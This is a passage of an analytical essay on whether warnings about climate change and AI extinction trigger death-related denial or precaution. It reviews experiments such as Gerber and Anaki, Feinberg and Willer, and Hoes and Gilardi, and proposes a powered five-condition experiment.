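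Smith and colleagues recommend a procedure that few of these studies followed. They advise using dental pain as the comparison topic, so that results are comparable, and cite evidence that distal defences are strongest after two or more delay tasks. Thirteen studies used dental pain, 22 had at least two delay tasks, and only about eight seem to have done both. The advice about delays may be wrong, since Rife and colleagues found that death-related words came to mind less readily after a delay.

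A bigger limitation for understanding warnings is that only nine of the 44 studies used climate change or another environmental threat as the reminder of death. In most of the others, people were reminded of death another way and then gave their views on the environment, so the results are weak evidence of how people react to an alarming message.

### A direct test of climate denial

In *The impact of death priming on climate change denial*, Gerber and Anaki (2024) tested whether denial depends on timing, as the theory implies. In a preregistered online experiment, 219 American Democrats and Republicans answered 15 true-or-false questions about either death or pain. Some then immediately completed a 16-item questionnaire on climate denial, which included the claim that warming is natural and does not depend on humans. The others spent five minutes on a word puzzle first.

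Among those who went straight on, people who had answered questions about death scored lower for denial (3.37 out of 6) than people who had answered questions about pain (3.69). The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to Dickinson's prediction for proximal defences. This is not a fair test of her argument, because the questions about death did not mention climate change, and denying that the planet is warming does not help people push away thoughts of death that have another source.

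After the word puzzle, Republicans who had answered questions about death scored higher for denial (4.01) than those who had answered questions about pain (3.41). The theory would predict this if doubt about climate change is part of many Republicans' worldview. But Gerber and Anaki are right to treat the result as preliminary, because the test of whether the two parties reacted differently was not significant (p = .359) and only 49 Republicans did the puzzle.

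Gerber and Anaki also say that the pattern among Republicans became significant only when they adjusted for how politically active people were. They asked about political activity at the end of the experiment, so the questions about death might have affected those answers.

The comparison group also gives reason for doubt. Before any adjustment, Republicans who had answered questions about pain averaged 3.95 for denial of climate change without the word puzzle and 3.38 with it. The theory doesn't explain why a word puzzle would reduce denial. Among Republicans who had answered questions about death, the average was 3.57 without the puzzle and 3.99 with it, a smaller difference. More than half of the apparent effect therefore came from people who had not been reminded of death.

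### When a warning makes the world seem unfair

Dire warnings could also lead to denial for reasons unrelated to death. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, started from the idea that many people believe the world is just, orderly and stable. That belief conflicts with a forecast that global warming will ruin the lives of children who did nothing to cause it. People can keep the belief by deciding that the forecast is wrong.

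*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study whose first experiment had 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley, rate statements about how just the world is. The students then read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the others read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut carbon emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming, according to the association's *Global warming warnings can backfire*.

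In the second experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, Feinberg and Willer tried to change how just the world seemed to 45 people by having them unscramble sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail". They then asked for their views on climate change. Across the two experiments, dire messages made people with a strong belief in a just world more sceptical about climate change if the messages offered no solution, and less sceptical if they offered one. People with a weak belief in a just world did not react this way.

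Denying a danger to protect a belief that the world is fair is a different mechanism from terror management, because it doesn't depend on having death in mind. A terror management theorist could reply that belief in a just world is part of a worldview, so a threat to it brings death to mind. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with a message about an injustice that kills nobody, such as farmers losing their land because of other people's pollution. If that message produced as much denial as one about deaths, fear of death would not be needed to explain the denial.

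An experiment with 45 people split into two groups has little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, described the 2011 studies as underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people in total. Feinberg also worked on the proposal, so both original researchers had accepted that their result needed checking.

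Jan Voelkel, another member of that team, led a related project that has since published its results. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first reports five replications of three highly cited strategies, which found limited evidence that the strategies persuade people. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by between one and four percentage points. None increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between Republicans and Democrats, which does not fit well with the idea that climate messages drive the two parties further apart.

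In another very large experiment, doom-laden messages were the most effective at getting people to share climate information on social media, increasing willingness to share by 12 per cent, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But they reduced support for climate policy among sceptics, and support for tree planting in the whole sample. In an essay on the website Resilience, some of the researchers suggest that people who think everyone is doomed see little point in making an effort. Such people have not denied the danger. They may fully believe the warning and share it, so the number of shares is a poor guide to whether a warning has increased support for precaution.

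### When people protect themselves

The terror management health model, which applies the theory to decisions about health, also explains why fear sometimes leads to precaution. In the model, precaution and denial are alternative proximal defences. Pyszczynski and colleagues used it to explain reactions to COVID-19. Some people drank more to take their minds off the virus, and some claimed that hospitals were inflating the number of deaths to get more funding.

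The model predicts that once thoughts of death have left conscious attention, people will defend their identity, which can help or harm their health. In the United States, liberals tended to approve of pandemic restrictions, while conservatives tended to see them as an attack on freedom. Pyszczynski and colleagues argue that thoughts of death widened this gap. They also point out that the people who joined mass protests against racial injustice, putting a cause they believed in ahead of their own safety, tended to share the politics of those who favoured social distancing.

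This account is an interpretation of events, and nobody tested it by varying how much people thought about death. Conflicting reports about the virus in partisan media might have divided Americans just as much if none of them had been afraid of dying. The model also needs a rule for when conscious fear leads people to protect themselves and when it leads them to deny the danger.

People may protect themselves only if they think they can do something useful. Smith and colleagues describe 2020 research on why people ignore advice to evacuate in extreme weather. Thoughts of death made evacuation less appealing because people felt they had little control, but they were more willing to leave when they could choose how to evacuate. This also fits the control account, in which helplessness matters more than death.

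### Do thoughts of death make people care more about the future?

Someone who hopes to live on through later generations has a reason to look after them. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism* by asking 299 Americans whether present or future generations' needs should have priority. Of those who had written about death, 63 per cent chose future generations, compared with 52 per cent of those who had written about going to the dentist and 46 per cent of those who had written about grocery shopping.

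Only the difference between the death and shopping groups was significant. That is weak evidence for an effect of death in particular, because writing about the dentist put people in as bad a mood as writing about death, while writing about shopping did not. The true gap between the death and dentist groups could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 percentage points. Hu and colleagues' calculation that their sample was large enough assumed an effect as large as the average in Burke's meta-analysis, an average that selective reporting had inflated. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they found between the death and dentist groups, they would have needed about 275 people in each group instead of about 100.

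A person can apparently put future generations first in principle while caring less about plans to help them. The people who had written about death also gave less importance to the United Nations' social development goals than either of the other groups did, and less importance to its ecological goals than the shopping group did. King and Williamson similarly found that reminders of death made students less favourable to protecting the environment.

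Precaution also requires patience, because its burdens come before its benefits. Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, had 118 students write about either death or dental pain. Immediately afterwards, the students made imaginary choices between $50 now and a larger sum in three months. Those who had written about death would wait for $66.67 on average, compared with $72.84 for those who had written about dental pain.

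In an earlier study, by contrast, people became more impatient after reading an article about violence and death in the twenty-first century, especially if they had grown up poor. Kelley and Schmeichel suggest that thinking about one's own death makes the future seem more valuable, whereas thinking about a dangerous world makes people want to take what they can get now.

An extinction warning is more like the article than like the essay questions. It also gives readers an ordinary reason to prefer money now, since they couldn't spend it after extinction. But people who are impatient about money can still care about preventing the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years might stop saving for retirement and also vote for a candidate who promises to prevent it.

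### Following the norm that comes to mind

Jonas and colleagues argued that people who have thought about death follow whichever social norm is most prominent in their minds, which could explain why thoughts of death lead to such different behaviour. In one of their experiments, thinking about death made people more pacifist only if they had just searched for words about pacifism in a puzzle. In another, it led people to set a higher bond for a woman arrested for prostitution only if they had security and conservative values in mind. This rule makes the theory easier to test, because the rule would be wrong if people who had thought about death moved away from the prominent norm.

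If the rule is correct, a campaigner could encourage precaution by bringing the right norm to mind. In 2010 Immo Fritsche and his colleagues reported that thoughts of death led people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways when a relevant norm was prominent. For example, people chose reusable cups more often and cut down less wood in a forestry game. In similar experiments on health, people shifted their intentions about vaccination or tanning towards the norm that the experimenters emphasised.

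However, Schindler and colleagues calculate that only one of Fritsche's three experiments, the forestry game, had a significant result. The wider evidence is also weak after correcting for selective reporting. In their meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations in the published experiments, but 0.05 (interval −0.06 to 0.16) in a selection model that also included unpublished ones.

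Some of the averages are also odd. Bringing a norm to mind had no significant effect on people who had not thought about death, although psychologists have often found that norms influence behaviour without a reminder of death. Among people who had not been reminded of the norm, thinking about death moved them slightly away from it, by 0.19 standard deviations. Selective reporting could explain both results. Researchers were looking for a contrast between groups. If a comparison group happened to lean away from the norm, the contrast would be larger and journals would have been more likely to publish the experiment.

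Effects were about twice as large when experimenters stated the norm openly (0.42) as when they hinted at it (0.20). If any of the effect is real, people who warn about AI might do better to name the value they are appealing to, such as a duty to future generations, than to hope readers think of it themselves.

### From viruses and climate change to AI

A person frightened by AI has no equivalent of a mask or an evacuation route. If conscious fear leads to precaution only when people see something useful to do, a warning about AI should include a measure that could work and a way for readers to support it. Solutions may also make a threat easier to believe in, as Feinberg and Willer's climate experiments suggest.

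Climate change is a closer parallel because its main precautions are also laws and treaties. But many of the studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed measured personal values or choices, such as whether people would buy greener products. They acknowledge that individual action may not cut emissions enough without government support. Shopping habits are also weak evidence of whether someone would support licensing AI companies or an international limit on computing power.

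Telling a pollster that you support a law takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, messages changed attitudes slightly but did not increase donations. Warnings about AI might likewise increase approval of regulation without persuading anyone to donate to a campaign for it.

Political precautions can also conflict with a person's identity, which washing one's hands normally does not. Someone who dislikes government regulation might accept that AI is dangerous until they learn that the proposed remedy is a new regulator, and then start to doubt the danger. Thoughts of death might strengthen that reaction, but the evidence is weak even for climate change, where Americans have had decades to divide along party lines. On questions about AI where the parties have no settled positions, a frightened reader would have no party line to follow.

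## What have experiments with AI extinction messages shown, and what test is missing?

Research on climate change and disease provides only indirect evidence of how people react to warnings about AI. Several teams have shown people messages about AI catastrophe, some with thousands of participants. They tested whether the messages persuaded people or distracted them from other problems. Apparently none tested whether a message made people think about death or feel more attached to their country.

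### The Zurich experiments

Critics of extinction warnings often complain that the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), from the University of Zurich, reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this complaint with 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

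In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five news headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about AI's current harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three sets would be written the same way.

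People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These differences are roughly a quarter of a standard deviation if answers had a standard deviation of about one point, which is common on such scales. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the team had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

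Worry about current harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of current harms 0.42 points lower (out of 10), but in the third they rated it 0.11 points higher. Neither difference was significant after correction. Every group thought AI more likely to cause current harms than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cautions that extinction warnings could still affect what institutions fund or regulate, even if they do not distract individuals.

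In these experiments, readers' views shifted towards the message on average, which counts against the simplest prediction of denial, that people who read a frightening message will decide the danger is not real. Some readers' views may still have shifted away from it, and people can say that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that their first question about capability mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be.

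The three experiments measured 19 outcomes. Some concerned precaution, such as support for AI governance and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article focuses on distraction and reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The closest measure to faith in technology was a rating of AI's capacity to bring benefits. This is only a rough proxy, because someone can believe that AI will cure diseases without trusting technology to solve the problems it creates.

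The list includes no measure of death thoughts or national attachment, though the samples were large. With about 1,200 people per group, the third experiment could have detected a change in patriotism as small as just over a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Other tests of AI messages

In an earlier experiment with a much shorter warning, Brewer and Wilson and their colleagues showed some Americans a sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and others a sentence about its power to improve lives. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent after the first sentence, 59 per cent after the second and 58 per cent with neither. The team also measured support for precaution by asking about funding and banning AI, but did not measure death thoughts or national attachment. The warning also mentioned disrupted lives, so the mention of extinction may not have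 contributed to the small drop.

In a May 2024 survey experiment with 3,165 Americans, some participants read a longer text, a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, including surveillance and harm done by unfeeling robots. Compared with people who had read only a definition of AI, they supported federal regulation more strongly (by 0.21 points out of 7) and agreed more that scientists should understand future problems before releasing new AI applications (by 0.31 points).

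The same researchers asked whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones, which is close to asking about techno-optimism. The article lowered faith in science by 0.22 points. If warnings about AI generally made people put more faith in progress, that score should have risen. But this article was about everyday risks, not extinction, so it may not have made readers think of death. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article, so people who would have rushed through it stayed in that group, and the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

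*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the only paper in this group that uses terror management theory to explain its results. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public on AI risk, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and about children did best and those about existential risk did worst, although existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

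Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of their own mortality, so a stark message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" triggers their defences and most of them dismiss it. The researchers did not measure thoughts of death, and their results give reason to doubt this explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could also kill the reader, did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues also offer explanations that do not involve death, including that people find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The extinction message's low ranking does not show that it backfires, since one theme has to come last in a forced ranking even if all six would increase support for regulation.

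People may also be poor judges of what persuades them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument, and estimated it again. One of the eleven arguments, a decoy, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

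In the main poll, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, when each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The poll had no questions about precaution, technology in general, death or the nation.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a larger change. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause extinction and Kestin raised objections. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, and the mean rose by six percentage points. The share who strongly agreed that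 reducing the risk should be a global priority, a loose measure of precaution, rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

There was no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if people were learning, since newcomers had more to learn, and terror management theory does not obviously predict it.

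Campaign groups have run less rigorous tests. In a pilot described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson gave people about three minutes of material on catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weak evidence, because asking people whether a message has changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

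The research firm Engagious had conservatives and liberals react to AI messages in focus groups in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that men and women in both groups responded well to a case for safety guardrails that began with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and only later turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups can suggest messages to test, but they cannot show that the order of the topics caused the favorable response.

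### Surveys of people who fear AI

Other researchers have asked people how they feel about AI without first showing them a warning. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Those who feared the singularity more had less favourable attitudes to AI (a correlation of −.30). Fear may have caused the dislike, or people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to fear the singularity.

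*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a June 2023 survey of 402 Americans. Most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's effects. The overall level of worry may well have changed in the three and a half years since the survey.

Religion matters to terror management theory because a believer can accept that humanity will end and still expect an afterlife. Coelho and colleagues found that people who were more religious expected worse consequences from superhuman AI, though the correlation was only .21 and the question was about harms such as loneliness. *God or the Machine?* examined religiosity and anxiety about AI among 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. Surveys like these could help researchers decide whom to recruit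 for an experiment, but they cannot show how an extinction warning affects people.

*Existential Anxiety and Psychological Defense Mechanisms in the AI Era* (Zhou, 2026), a conference poster, is closer to terror management theory in its subject. It hypothesizes that people with more existential anxiety about AI will rely more on defences such as repression and denial, but the abstract gives no results. The design compares more and less anxious people through questionnaires and interviews, so it could not show that a message caused the defences.

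In early December 2026, two web searches and one search of the preprint server arXiv paired the terms "terror management" and "mortality salience" with AI. They found no study that showed people an AI extinction message and then used measures from terror management research. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover PsycINFO, the main database of psychological research, or look separately for work on fear appeals or on describing AI as a race between countries. The closest study they found was the experiment by Rihs and colleagues, which used an apocalyptic video that was not about AI.

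### Why a change of mind is not enough

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction. She then reads that leading AI scientists have warned of it, and judges that they would be twice as likely to do so if the danger were real. By Bayes' rule, she should now put the chance at about 9.5 per cent. She may reasonably want stricter rules on AI as a result, even if she felt no fear of death.

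Readers whose estimates move in opposite directions may both be reasoning normally. If her brother thinks scientists at AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, he might judge the warning to be half as likely if the danger were real as if it were not. His estimate should then fall from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. An experimenter who saw only the two changes might mistake them for the polarisation that terror management theory predicts.

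Something similar may explain an odd result in the AI Impacts polls. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It mentioned 5 per cent as an example of the odds experts give, but the median participant had started at 11 per cent, so for many participants the experts' figure was a reason to worry less.

More support for winning an AI race would not be clear evidence of a nationalist defence either. A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI could be immensely powerful, and some readers will conclude that their own country should control it. Their reasoning may be bad, but it is about AI and need not be a defence against thoughts of death.

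To find evidence of terror management, researchers need to look for changes that the warning gives readers no reason to make. A good test would be to have readers rate how much they like the writer of an essay about their country's landscape and traditions, because a warning about AI has no bearing on how likeable that writer is. If readers liked the writer more after the warning, weighing the evidence would not explain it. If terror management is the cause, the increase should be smaller after an AI message that is just as alarming but does not mention death.

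### The missing test

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to one of five short texts:

- AI could escape human control and kill everyone, including the reader, within ten years.
- AI could put most people permanently out of work within ten years, without killing anyone.
- A new virus could kill everyone, including the reader, within ten years.
- An undetected heart condition could kill the reader within ten years, while the world carries on as usual.
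- A town has restored its railway station.

After reading, participants would write a few sentences about how the text made them feel and what they thought would happen to them. This would make the heart condition text similar to the usual writing task about death. The first four texts would give the same odds, and a pilot study would check that people found them about equally believable and upsetting. Some of the claims would have to be fictional, so the researchers would need to tell participants so at the end.

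Half the participants would go straight to the next task, and half would first spend five minutes on a puzzle. Many terror management researchers would consider the puzzle essential, but Rife and colleagues recommend leaving it out, so including both versions would test both views.

The researchers would then randomly split each group into four subgroups. The first would complete word fragments, some of which could become words about death and others words about machines or illness. This would show whether death came to mind more readily than the text's other subjects. The second would rate two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it, neither mentioning AI. The third would say how far they trusted technology to solve problems in farming, energy and medicine. The fourth would estimate the danger from AI, say whether they supported a halt to its development, and decide whether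 to give part of their payment to a group campaigning for one.

Each measure would use different people, so that one task could not affect the next. If rating a patriotic essay relieves thoughts of death, someone who had just rated one would turn fewer word fragments into death-related words. A week or two beforehand, everyone would answer questions about their patriotism, trust in technology, belief in an afterlife and views on AI, so that the texts could not influence their answers.

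The accounts predict different changes in how much more people like the essay praising their country than the one criticising it, compared with those who read about the railway station:

| Account | AI kills everyone | AI takes most jobs | Virus kills everyone | Heart condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of death | Increase | No change | Increase | Increase |
| Loss of a lasting future | No change or decrease | No change | No change or decrease | Increase |
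| Shared fate | No change or decrease | No change | No change or decrease | Increase |
| Lost meaning, certainty or control, or a need for allies | Increase | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Weighing the evidence | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The second and third accounts predict the same results here, but only the shared-fate account predicts more warmth towards foreigners. A few questions about cooperation with other countries would therefore distinguish the two. Testing the accounts in the fourth row would require more versions of the AI text, such as one in which the government has a credible plan.

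If the fear-of-death account is right, the increases should appear only after the puzzle. Someone who is only weighing evidence should give much the same answers before and after it, allowing for a little forgetting.

A reader who weighs the evidence might trust technology slightly less after either AI text, as readers of the mock news article did, but the heart condition text should not change their trust. On the fear-of-death account, both the heart condition text and the AI extinction text should increase trust among people who already admired technology and reduce it among people who distrusted it. If extinction removes the comfort of a lasting future, admirers should trust technology more only after the heart condition text. On the control account, the AI texts could increase trust in technologies expected to restore order.

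The most revealing result on precaution might come from the people who read about a heart condition, because that text contains no information about AI. If it made cautious people more supportive of halting AI development and enthusiasts more opposed, the change would be hard to explain as ordinary reasoning. If people were weighing the evidence, support for a halt should rise after the AI extinction text, perhaps a little after the one about jobs, and not at all after the other two. People in denial would give lower estimates of the danger from AI, and the theory predicts this mainly among those who answer straight away.

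The word fragments would help explain a failure to find the predicted reactions. If the AI extinction text produced no more death-related words than the railway station did, the sensible conclusion would be that such warnings do not remind people of death, and the theory would not have been tested. If the text produced many more and the essay ratings still did not change, that would be evidence against the theory.

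### How many people the test would need

Researchers need about 15.7/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at a two-sided 5 per cent significance threshold. The r of .18 that Chen's team recommends to replicators converts to a d of about 0.37, which requires about 117 people per group. The *Many Labs 4* estimate of d, 0.07, requires about 3,200 per group.

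Some of the comparisons in the table are this simple. To test whether thinking about a heart condition makes people more patriotic than thinking about extinction by AI, researchers can directly compare a group that does one with a group that does the other.

Testing whether an effect disappears without the puzzle requires four times as many participants as testing for the effect alone. Researchers must measure the gap between the heart condition and railway groups among people who did the puzzle and among people who did not, then subtract one gap from the other. Both gaps are uncertain, so each group has to be twice as large, and there are four groups instead of two.

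| True effect (d) | Two groups compared directly | Does the effect vanish without the puzzle? | All five texts, with and without the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 234 | 940 | 2,300 |
| 0.20 | 785 | 3,100 | 7,900 |
| 0.07 | 6,400 | 26,000 | 64,000 |

These totals are for one measure. If each of the four measures were given to different people, the full design would need about 9,400 people to detect an effect of 0.37, 31,000 for 0.20 and 256,000 for 0.07. The researchers would also have to name their main comparison in advance, because a 5 per cent threshold applied to dozens of comparisons would produce several false positives. Testing three main comparisons, with a stricter threshold to allow for that, would require about a third more people.

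Detecting an effect of 0.07 is probably not worth recruiting a quarter of a million participants. A warning that shifted patriotism by that little would hardly matter to a campaigner deciding what to say, unless people saw it repeatedly and the effects added up. A reasonable compromise would be to look for effects of 0.20 and have everyone answer all four sets of questions in random order. That would take about 7,900 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited, though the tasks would interfere with each other somewhat.

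A cheaper first step would be to give people only the five texts and the word fragments, without the puzzle. In the replication by Rife and colleagues, students who went straight to the fragments seem to have formed about 0.25 more death-related words on average if they had written about death. If the AI extinction text had a similar effect, about 220 people per text, or 1,100 in all, would probably be enough to detect it. If it did not, researchers could look for a more personal or vivid warning before paying for the larger experiment.
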